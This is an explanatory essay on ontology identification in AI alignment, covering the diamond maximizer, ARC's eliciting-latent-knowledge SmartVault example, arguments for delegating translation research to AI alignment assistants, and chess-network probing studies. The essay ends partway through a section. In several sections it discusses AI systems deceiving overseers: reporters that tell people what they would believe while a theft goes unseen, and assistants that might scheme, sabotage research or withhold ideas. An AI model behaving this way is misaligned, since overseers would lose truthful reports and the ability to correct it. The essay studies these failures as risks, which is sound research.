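# Leaving the translation of AI concepts to AI assistants

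## What an ontology is and what translating one means

An AI system that plans or predicts relies on a model that represents the world in terms of objects, atoms, pixels, or quantities that have no ordinary name. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, the set of concepts in which a person or an AI represents the world is called its *ontology*. The term is narrower here than in philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. People state their goals and ask their questions in a human ontology. An advanced AI may use a different one, in which case an instruction about diamonds has no clear meaning within the system until someone finds what in its world model corresponds to a diamond. Finding that correspondence is called *ontology identification*. Researchers disagree about how hard it will be and when it has to be done, and some would leave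 it until AI systems can help.

### A goal stated in carbon atoms

The usual illustration is the diamond maximizer, an imaginary program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the program vast computing power and uses diamond because its amount can be defined precisely in physical terms, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Since diamond is simple, any remaining difficulty must come from something other than human values being complicated and hard to write down.

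*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, the explanatory website that also hosted Yudkowsky's page, gives an example of what could go wrong. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. The AI's world model represents each atom as a record containing a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function, which assigns a value to each possible state of the world, counts the type-6 records that list exactly four other type-6 atoms. As long as the model consists of such records, this count is the amount of diamond. Then experiments reveal nuclear physics, and the AI adopts a better model that contains protons and electrons, or quantum fields, but no type-6 records. The count is now zero for every possible future, so the AI has no reason to prefer a future with diamonds.

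If the programmers forbid any model that lacks classical atoms, the simplest permitted hypothesis that fits the new data is probably that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the AI's webcam. The AI then tries to maximize diamond in the supposed universe that contains this computer.

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons would carry the goal over to the new description almost without noticing. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and leaves it as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that rebinding requires choices that the old goal didn't settle. For example, carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, so someone has to decide whether diamond made from it counts. Yudkowsky's full definition allows any number of neutrons, but only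 someone who already knew about neutrons could have written that clause. The article compares this to a person who cares about people, learns that minds have parts, and must then decide how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts.

Programmers may know what diamonds are and still not know where to find them in the AI's model. This can happen whenever a learning system finds a more efficient way to represent things. The trouble would probably start this way rather than with new physics, because according to Arbital, this is likely to happen long before any AI revises physics.

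A commenter on the article thought the difficulty arises only when people write goals by hand, which the commenter believed everyone already regarded as a dead end. The commenter expected that whatever process taught the AI what a "programmer" is would also preserve the meaning when the physics changed. The point about hand-written goals seems right, but a trained system must first have learned the concept that people meant, and it might have learned a similar one instead.

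### Translation as a function

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a general form for the solution four years before Yudkowsky's page. If O₀ is the agent's old ontology, O₁ is its new one, and U is a utility function on the states of O₀, we need a function φ that maps each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over such states. Then U∘φ (apply φ, then U) gives a value to every state of the new ontology without changing the goal the programmers wrote.

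De Blanc's test case was an agent in a corridor, which it at first models as four cells in a row. The agent can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc had a program search for a φ, and a second map in the other direction, that would let each model replace the other in predicting the effect of a step and what the agent would see afterwards. The best of ten runs matched the ends, sent the new second cell to the old second and the new fourth to the old third, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. Under U∘φ, the right-hand cell is worth 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the new middle cell would have been worth about a half, which is less obviously right.

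De Blanc called the method ad hoc and admitted that it becomes intractable for large ontologies. It also requires both models to be written as tables of transition probabilities, which a trained neural network does not come with.

The alignment researcher Erik Jenner made the same composition into a test for alignment proposals in general, in a post titled *How are you dealing with ontology identification*. Suppose that researchers somehow obtained a perfect account of human values. It would be a function, U_human, that takes a state of the world described in human concepts and returns a number. An AI choosing between plans needs a function, U_AI, that takes a state described in its own concepts. The two do not fit together without a translation, τ, from states in the AI's ontology to states in the human one:

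U_AI = U_human∘τ

We value a state by translating it with τ and then evaluating the result with U_human. Better psychology improves U_human, but however good it gets, it does not provide τ.

Ordinary training on human ratings already uses a τ implicitly. People watch clips of a system's behaviour and score them, and a reward model learns to predict the scores. People score what they believe is happening in a clip, so the reward model amounts to U_human∘τ, where τ maps each clip to that belief. This does no harm when viewers are right, and Jenner accepts that some tasks may need nothing better. But if a clip misleads viewers, the system gets full reward for an outcome that only looks good.

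One commenter on the post pointed out that the same failure could equally be described as human bias, in that people do value the real state of the world but tend to rate misleading footage highly. This is a fair point, and it makes calling the problem "translation" partly a choice of description. The choice makes little practical difference, though, because, as the commenter suspected, anyone correcting for the bias would have to express it in terms of the AI's world model, which again requires translation. Another objection was that training might yield the correct τ by default. Jenner agreed that it might, but thought it frightening to rely on this without better arguments.

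More recent formal work keeps the same structure. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a linear map τ. A human evaluator with access to τ would have the same beliefs as the model about the features of each outcome, and the evaluator's feedback would no longer be ambiguous, but such a map is difficult to obtain.

### The SmartVault

The best-known account of how a wrong τ could go unnoticed is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot see for themselves. ARC described the core difficulty of ELK as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

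Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The controls are too complicated for a person, so an AI operates them. Its main part is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best. People can't understand many of these action sequences. Some might keep the diamond safe, but others might let a thief replace it with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would score just as well.

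To predict that a camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, an extra output that shares this computation and that developers train to answer questions in human language. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and human labellers can be confident of the answers. They hope the reporter will then answer truthfully in hard cases too.

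Suppose the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. A truthful reporter would search the positions for the diamond, check which human option its coordinates fall under, and set the human variable to that option. This procedure is τ for a single question, and it is short because the predictor still has "diamond" among its values. If the values were only atoms, the procedure would first have to recognise a diamond, and would need something like Yudkowsky's rule about four bonds.

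A reporter that works this way is a *direct translator*. It answers by translating the predictor's own picture of the world into human concepts. Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which ignores most of that picture. It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and predicted footage alone, and gives that as its answer. The two compare as follows when someone asks where the diamond is.

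| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | In the vault | In the vault |
| A robber takes it in full view | In the robber's pack | In the robber's pack |
| A robber takes it after tampering that viewers notice | In the robber's pack | In the robber's pack |
| A robber takes it after tampering that no viewer could notice | In the robber's pack | In the vault |

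The training data can come only from the first three rows, because nobody can label the fourth correctly. On those rows the two reporters give identical answers and earn identical scores, so good performance there is weak evidence about which of them training has produced. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces them. If training produces a human simulator, asking it questions adds no protection, because the search procedure will again favour plans that fool people.

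In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system. They renamed the human simulator the "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be a person. The original pair of terms is still in use, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under a range of oversight standards.

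A correct translation is harder to define in general than the vault example suggests. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no precise account of what makes a translation correct, or even of why a correct one should exist. Their intuition is that both world models predict well because both correspond to reality, so the right τ maps the AI's model to reality and then reality to the human model.

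They give one exact example, set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine humans who see only counts of live cells in large blocks and who think in terms of moving objects. One type of object, D, has size five and travels diagonally. The predictor tracks individual cells. Asked for the probability that a D is at some place at some time, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up a D and adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears at that place and time. The human simulator computes the counts that people would observe and then infers objects from those counts as people would.

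ARC's researchers set aside the borderline cases that exist outside such constructed worlds. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, the right answer is unclear, much as it was with carbon-14. The "narrow" version of ELK asks for true answers only where the question is already clear to humans and the answer is unambiguous, and a human simulator does not meet even this requirement.

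### Kinds of mismatch

In the examples so far, the AI's concepts are finer-grained than the human ones, such as atoms instead of diamonds, or cells instead of moving objects. Christiano and colleagues add the example of people who think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms and empty space. They consider such mismatches useful for building simple test cases but not very likely to occur. If one did occur, they expect that ordinary science would work unusually well, by tracing how the new structures give rise to the old ones, and that the right translation would be relatively easy to identify.

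A mismatch can also arise because the AI's concepts are higher-level than ours. An AI might forecast society using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Its forecasts would still have implications for individuals, and it should predict well what each of them will say. But nothing in its model would obviously correspond to what someone actually prefers, so a reporter asked about this could easily fall back on what a human would guess.

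They worry most, by far, about a third, "messy" case, in which the AI's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They only sketch it, as rules about how to think that are tangled up with beliefs about particular things, or as a mass of correlations that captures real regularities without any hierarchy. Their evidence was that large language models in 2021 contained some structures that people could recognise and a good deal that they could not. The map from (x, y, z) positions to "inside the vault" is a poor guide to this case, because there may be no short function that translates the AI's concepts into human ones. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be when a question refers to something with no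 counterpart in the AI's model.

ARC's researchers were unsure whether such mismatches would arise. They thought it plausible that models mostly use familiar concepts that people have not yet located, and they could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK.

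## The argument for leaving the problem to AI assistants

If an AI's concepts diverge from ours in a way that matters, they may do so late, when AI systems already do much of the research that people do now. Some researchers hope those systems will then work out how to translate them. These researchers usually have alignment as a whole in mind and rarely spell out the reasoning for ontology identification in particular. The argument below applies their reasoning to translation.

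1. Human and AI concepts diverge dangerously only in systems above human level.
2. Before anyone builds such a system, *alignment assistants* (AI systems that do alignment research, from running experiments to proposing theories) will do translation research at least as well as people.
3. People will be able to check the assistants' results.
4. People will be able to trust the assistants.
5. There will be time to use the assistants for this, and developers will choose to do so.

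Therefore, human work on ontology identification now is worth less than other work.

This is the *deferral argument*. Its conclusion is about priorities, so someone could accept it and still think translation is the hardest problem in the field.

Premises 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. A proof that a computer can verify is useful even if nobody trusts the assistant that wrote it, and an assistant known to be honest and competent would need little checking. The other three premises have no substitute. Each of the five can fail while the rest hold, so it makes sense to test them one at a time.

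Premise 1 assumes more than it may seem to. **[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions** predicts that a model's ontology will move further from the human one as the model becomes more capable, especially above human level. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* reconstructs Yudkowsky's outlook, in which AI ontologies also become more alien as AIs become more powerful. Both describe a gradual change, and the deferral argument works only if that change stays harmless until the assistants are good enough to deal with it.

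### ARC's two hopes

Christiano and colleagues outlined this argument in 2021, as a view that others held. They thought that anyone optimistic about alignment working out in practice was implicitly relying on one of two hopes.

One possibility is that ELK will turn out to be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. The simplest way of training a reporter may be enough, or researchers may find out what a model knows by studying its internal workings. Collin Burns's *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), for example, suggests that methods that don't depend on human labels might recover even superhuman beliefs from a network's internal representations.

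The other hope is a version of the deferral argument. ELK will eventually be a problem for superintelligent systems, but developers can use weaker ones for a while. They would train these with methods that break a task into pieces people can understand, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, might lower the risk that the weaker systems are only pretending to cooperate. These systems would then help people reach a safer position, for example by solving alignment themselves.

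If the first hope is right, there is no problem to leave to AI assistants. People who hold the second hope accept that the problem is real and rely on AI systems to solve it in time. Christiano and colleagues had not spoken to anyone who thought the problem was real but was content never to solve it. Never solving it would mean, in their example, letting AIs build a factory in Tanzania without people being able to tell whether it makes tiny drones intended to kill everyone.

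ARC's "plan A" was to avoid depending on either hope by finding a training method that makes a model report what it knows, no matter how training has shaped its internals. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists. If it doesn't, or if nobody finds it in time, some version of the second hope may be the only option left.

### A minimal viable product

Jan Leike has been developing the case for automated alignment research since 2022, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A minimal viable product for alignment* takes its name from the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike's minimal viable product is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

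Leike reasoned that people may not be able to discover a complete solution to alignment, but might still recognise one. He found it much easier to judge whether an idea was promising than to come up with one, and asked what the best of a million ideas from a future language model would look like. He also pointed out that if people can't judge proposals even with AI help, good proposals written by humans will have trouble getting adopted too.

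Leike required only that the assistant sometimes say something helpful, not that it report everything it knows about a topic. This is important for ontology identification because it means work could begin before anyone had solved ELK. That requirement is reasonable if the assistant leaves out useful ideas, but less reasonable if it leaves out a flaw in its own proposal.

Leike described the plan in more detail in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), shortly after OpenAI announced a team to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. He expected the team's ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, to be automated whatever alignment researchers did. Their job was to automate the rest, including deciding which experiments would improve human oversight and what to do after finishing a paper. He thought they would have to automate 99% or 99.9%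 of all tasks to multiply research output by a hundred or a thousand, respectively.

The assistant would not need long-term goals of its own. People would give it small, self-contained tasks and judge each result as it came, without waiting years to see whether the project succeeded. An assistant trained this way might be less capable than one trained on final outcomes. Leike thought this was acceptable because the assistant would not have to compete in a market, and the main alternative to using it was to hire more people.

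Filan asked what would be left for the assistant to do, since a useful one would have to be smart, creative and good at thinking about misalignment, and people would already have had to align it. Leike answered that aligning a roughly human-level system and aligning a superintelligence are different problems. People would align the human-level system with extensions of current methods. That system would then work out how to align a better version of itself, which would do the same for its successor, until some later system could do research very different from today's, perhaps with mathematical guarantees.

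For ontology identification, this answer depends on premise 1, because people can leave translation to the assistants only if they can align the first assistants without it.

### "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly"

Leike restated the case in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, with more evidence and more confidence. He wrote that the goal is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He gave two reasons why this should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. First, people will be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing, since alignment is their own field. Second, if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, a human-level AI researcher can too.

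By then Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts. It had also been passing the team's brainstorming interview for researchers since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This is good evidence that the tools save labour, but weaker evidence for premise 2, because translation research may need kinds of theory that nobody has yet, and passing a brainstorming interview doesn't show that a model can produce them.

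Leike wrote that current methods work only if people can read and understand what models produce, and he called the problem of what to do once they no longer can unsolved. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which experts may disagree. They made little progress and didn't really know why.

His main answer was to choose research whose progress people can measure. For example, an auditing model can try to provoke another model into misbehaving while a third judges the result. This gives developers a score to improve. Where no good score exists, assistants could try a great many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments.

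It is unclear how much this would help with translation. Researchers can score a reporter only on questions whose answers they know, and a human simulator scores as well on those questions as a direct translator does. An assistant told to raise the score might do so without getting any closer to a correct translation.

A reader of Leike's post raised a different difficulty. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research, the same mistake may appear everywhere, with no independent group to notice it. Repeating an experiment with the same model would not remove the mistake. The reader added that checking only the fuzzy tasks would not help much, because even writing code involves many small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention.

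### Checkable research first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether people should try to work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves or first build an "alignment MVP", a term he took from Leike. He used it to mean AI labour that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

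His argument for the second route is that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build the superintelligence could therefore build the MVP, then use its help to build the superintelligence. But people who could build the MVP might be unable to build an aligned superintelligence directly.

This comparison of the two routes seems right, but it doesn't help much in deciding what people should work on in the meantime, because building the MVP may require progress on translation.

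Carlsmith also proposed automating the research in order of how easily people can evaluate it. Work that aims to improve a number is the easiest to judge. Next comes what he called normal science, where people can test hypotheses by experiment or check the mathematics. The hardest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it, as in philosophy, and he considered humanity's record of reaching agreement on such research much weaker. He would automate the checkable research first, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research and of predicting how AIs will behave on tasks that people can't easily judge.

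Parts of ontology identification would fall into each of the three categories. Raising a reporter's accuracy on questions with known answers means improving a number. Finding the part of a network that represents a diamond, and testing this by altering it, is normal science. Explaining what makes a translation correct when the AI's concepts have no human counterpart is conceptual research. Under Carlsmith's plan, assistants would therefore reach the conceptual part late, after doing a great deal of other work.

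Carlsmith named three ways the plan could fail, which closely match premises 3 to 5. People might be unable to evaluate the research. The assistants might be scheming, or secretly seeking power, and so sabotage the work or hold back their best ideas. Or developers might not provide enough time, computing power and staff. He thought any of these failures was plausible but still believed there was "a real shot". His plan does not require people to step aside, since an alignment MVP could keep working under human supervision.

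### Help that may be necessary

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives a different reason for wanting AI help. He regards generalization, or how a system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on, as the fundamental challenge of alignment. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of it, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI".

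Such a theory would bear directly on ELK, because whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator is a question about generalization. If Pachocki is right, people may be unable to answer that question with theory without help, however early they start.

OpenAI therefore made it a priority to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while finding ways to keep people involved. But Pachocki did not think developers could simply carry on as they were until that help was available. Without a theory, he wrote, testing alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves, and OpenAI's main way of testing them was becoming less reliable. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. On his account,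 premise 5 holds only if developers and governments act to make it true.

### How far the advocates go

Leike, Carlsmith and Pachocki all want AI systems to do much of the alignment work, but none of them concludes that people should leave ontology identification alone until AI systems can do that work. That conclusion is hard to find in print without heavy qualification.

In the comments on Leike's 2022 post, one person who liked his plan called AI help a significant part of their optimism and thought it might make their own research irrelevant in the long run. They still considered getting good research out of early AI systems only "comparably important" to doing alignment research directly, because delegation could fail in many ways. Another commenter who liked the plan put about 30% on a claim close to the deferral argument's conclusion, that people should focus on making the most of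 the moment when models can do alignment research rather than on making progress now.

The sharpest disagreement in that discussion was over premise 3. A critic objected that if people select the proposals that look best to them, they also select the ones that are best at fooling them. The commenter who favoured dividing the effort replied that this depends on the field, since a good result is far easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics but not in some other fields, and alignment seemed to lie somewhere in between. Someone else thought philosophy was a better comparison, because informal arguments with hidden flaws easily persuade people there. Translation may resemble mathematics when someone is testing a proposed τ, and philosophy when they are deciding what would make it correct.

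### Putting off questions of value

The deferral argument is easy to confuse with ARC's proposal to defer a different problem. Christiano and colleagues would leave the hard questions about what people ultimately want to wiser humans in the future. They thought that narrow elicitation, the narrow version of ELK, might be enough to keep people safe until then. Two of their examples show the limits of what counts as narrow.

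In one example, an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing fundamental fields, while people think of solid objects that persist. A person asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should answer yes, even if it has no concept of a chair as one lasting thing, because for the person, its being the same chair explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05.

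Now suppose that someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with a matching one. It would be plainly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it, even if the thief used technology that no human understands. If someone instead replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people might disagree about whether it was still the same chair, but it would still be false that nothing had happened to it. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from the other possible explanations, but it doesn't have to settle what makes a chair the same chair.

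In the other example, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. If ten people catch flu at a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such an outbreak, ARC's researchers would like the AI to report that miasma was present. If the guests were poisoned instead, the AI should report that there was no miasma, even though the overseers might blame miasma in both cases. But the researchers wouldn't reject a solution to ELK for getting this wrong. The human idea of miasma is too limited to give the question a definite answer, and they regarded deciding what the AI should say as a problem for philosophy.

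*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes how philosophers deal with such problems. They propose an analysis of a concept such as knowledge, test it against cases, and adjust either the analysis or their judgements about the cases until the two agree. ARC's plan allows people to do this slowly.

Christiano and colleagues sketched a chain of delegation to show how people could leave such questions for later and still give a powerful AI a goal. A person uses narrow questions to find out what would happen to them over the next day under each of the AI's possible plans, then picks the future version of themselves they would most trust to decide what comes next. For example, they might prefer the one who had eaten to the one who had missed a meal. The chosen successor picks another in the same way, and so on. Later successors have had time to learn and reflect, so they can judge matters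 that the first person could not, such as whether some alien form of life has moral value. The AI then chooses its action by predicting what the last successor would prefer.

The early choices in this chain need only ordinary facts, but the facts have to be true. If the AI had replaced tomorrow's successor with an actor, a human simulator might still report that the successor is well, and every later choice would then rest with the wrong person. ARC's researchers meant the chain as an illustration and listed several problems with it, but it shows that people can safely put off questions of value only once they have narrow elicitation. The deferral argument would put off narrow elicitation itself, so ARC's willingness to wait on values doesn't support it.

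### Subhuman and superhuman concepts

*Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* makes another distinction relevant to what people could leave for later. "Mesatranslation" covers problems that arise because a system represents a goal in cruder concepts than human ones. In the essay's example, an AI told to make people happy puts electrodes in their brains, because its representation of the goal leaves out most of what the instruction meant. "Metatranslation" covers translation between human concepts and superhuman ones.

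The essay predicts that ordinary AI research will solve most of the former, since better models represent human ideas better. On this view, the standard examples for beginners are misleading, and much of the diamond maximizer's difficulty arose because nobody then knew how to give a machine useful concepts. The essay says metatranslation is harder and probably not always possible. It compares the gap to the one between humans and rats, and challenges anyone who thinks metatranslation is obviously possible to try translating a rat's model of the world into human terms.

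This supports part of the deferral argument. People can probably leave mesatranslation to the general improvement of AI, and may not need alignment assistants for it. But a model can understand human concepts well without giving people access to concepts they lack. Even a simple question can require metatranslation. To answer "Is this the same chair?", an AI that thinks only in terms of fields would have to translate out of an unfamiliar ontology. Under the deferral argument, the assistants would mainly handle cases like this, where a person asks a superhuman model an ordinary question.

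The essay placed every translation problem of its day on the subhuman side because it held that models strictly lagged behind people. One commenter doubted "strictly" and thought models were probably right at the threshold.

Another commenter saw no need to build an AI as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above rats. A large organisation of AIs, each as capable as a human genius and running a thousand times faster, might be powerful enough to carry humanity into a long period of reflection. This approach would avoid the hardest translation problem as long as nobody built a greater intelligence. It assumes that the organisation would keep thinking in concepts that people share, even after doing centuries of research in a few months.

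## Whether concepts diverge only above human level: games and science

The first premise of the deferral argument is that human and AI concepts diverge dangerously only in systems above human level. Board games allow a clean test of part of this premise, because computers passed the best human players years ago and people have written down centuries of thought about the same positions. Science is closer to the argument's subject but harder to use as a test.

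### The alien and convergent predictions

John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* states both of the main predictions about how concepts change as AI systems improve. Wentworth expects the *natural abstraction hypothesis* to hold, at least roughly. According to this hypothesis, capable learners that study the same world end up with much the same concepts. Most human concepts would then have a faithful and fairly short translation into a strong AI's ontology. Wentworth takes Yudkowsky to expect the opposite, at least for the concepts that matter. A faithful translation of those concepts would then be very long in the AI's internal language, so developers would need great precision to instil them. Wentworth sees about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

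Neither prediction gives human level any special role. In the passage Wentworth quotes, Yudkowsky already calls the contents of GPT-3 "incredibly alien", although that 2020 language model was far below human level at most tasks. If concepts converge, most of them should stay translatable however capable the system becomes. Premise 1 instead requires concepts to stay close to ours up to about human level and drift away afterwards. If that happened, researchers would see human concepts appear in a system as it improved and fade as it overtook people.

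Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more detailed prediction. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because the concept of an electron helps to predict the natural world. He expected concepts about actions to diverge more, and *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals, to diverge much more. His example of a reflective concept was "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He considered human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

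Another commenter objected that values also help to predict the world, since the world contains people. On this view, an AI that forecasts human behaviour well should represent human values fairly explicitly, whether or not it shares them. The two commenters disagree about values, but both link divergence to what a concept is used for rather than to whether the AI exceeds human level.

### Human concepts in a player that never saw a human game

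Networks that learn from human text or labels may pick up human concepts by copying them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, avoids this problem because it learned only by playing against itself. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) therefore calls it an ideal independent test.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's neural network for human concepts. The network passes each position through 20 blocks of computation, and every block produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers took 100,000 positions from human games and computed the value of a concept in each, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops. Then they fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum that predicts this value from the activations of one block, and scored it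 on positions that were not used to fit it. They repeated this for every block and for versions of the network saved at different points over a million training steps. Some of the concepts were parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

The probes found many of the concepts, but for most of them they did poorly until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly across the network's first ten blocks and then levelled off. The researchers also estimated how much value AlphaZero gave each type of piece, and after 128,000 steps the values had settled close to those in beginners' books. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) affected its evaluations first, and subtler factors such as king safety and mobility did so later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author,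 found a similar order when he reviewed games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results.

This is strong evidence against the most extreme form of the alien prediction. AlphaZero acquired concepts that chess players use, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for thinking like a person. Later work also supports this conclusion. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* describes a language model that was trained only on written sequences of moves but learned to represent the board. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites research that found tactical concepts inside a more recent type of chess network.

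For two concepts, though, McGrath and colleagues saw something like the rise and fall that premise 1 requires. Probes for Stockfish's "threats" score became more accurate as AlphaZero improved, then less accurate as it improved further. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later blocks.

There are less dramatic explanations than AlphaZero outgrowing human ideas. This kind of probe finds a concept only if a weighted sum can recover it, so the network may have kept the information in another form. The later blocks may also be devoted to selecting a move. Stockfish's formula is also a questionable stand-in for what people think. Stockfish searches more deeply whenever players are exchanging pieces, so its formula doesn't have to account for how an exchange will end, but AlphaZero's network does. McGrath and colleagues looked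 at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score had made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Most human players would have taken that into account too, so in these positions the network was closer to human judgment than the formula was.

The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any concept in advance. They recognised some patterns, but most of those in the later blocks remained unexplained. These could be alien concepts or familiar ones that nobody thought to test, and the researchers cannot tell which with this method.

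Separate training runs disagreed about openings. In one position from the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of the four trained networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. But this is weak evidence against convergence, because a learner has no reason to prefer one of two equally good moves. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about the concepts learners use to describe a position, and learners can share those concepts and still choose different moves.

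### Fading concepts at grandmaster strength

Human concepts can become hard to find in a network even if it isn't superhuman. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess network with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays at a rating of about 2750, which only the strongest grandmasters reach, and picks moves without searching through possible continuations. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

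The team tested for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge. With their best method, probes in the early layers were correct about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%.

The experiment by Lomasov and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the model becomes less human-like in its thinking as it becomes more capable. They compared the layers of a single finished network, where a later layer is a later step in working out a move, not a stronger player. By layer 15, the network may have already used its information about the centre to favour some move and no longer store it separately. To show that capability causes the change, they would need to compare weaker and stronger networks, which is closer to what McGrath and colleagues did with their saved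 versions.

The result still counts against a simple version of premise 1. If researchers can lose track of ideas as basic as control of the centre inside a network no stronger than the best humans, they can't assume that a system's concepts become hard to read only above human level.

The same team tested the network on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings don't help. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted to standard chess did worse on these positions. The researchers describe a fall of 10–20% and take it as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, but their results table shows falls of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the concept and the method. The smallest fall is for control of the centre, which means the same thing in both games.

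The network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so some of its distance from human concepts there may come from weakness. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* predicts that weak systems will have this kind of gap and that ordinary progress in AI will close it. Either weakness or great strength could make a system hard to interpret, and a low probe score alone doesn't show which is responsible.

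### What four grandmasters learned

Searching a system for human concepts cannot reveal the concepts it has that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for concepts in the network itself and tried to teach people what they found.

They first looked for signs that there was anything new to find. They ran positions from grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and those from the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain some things that human games lack, though most of the space is probably shared.

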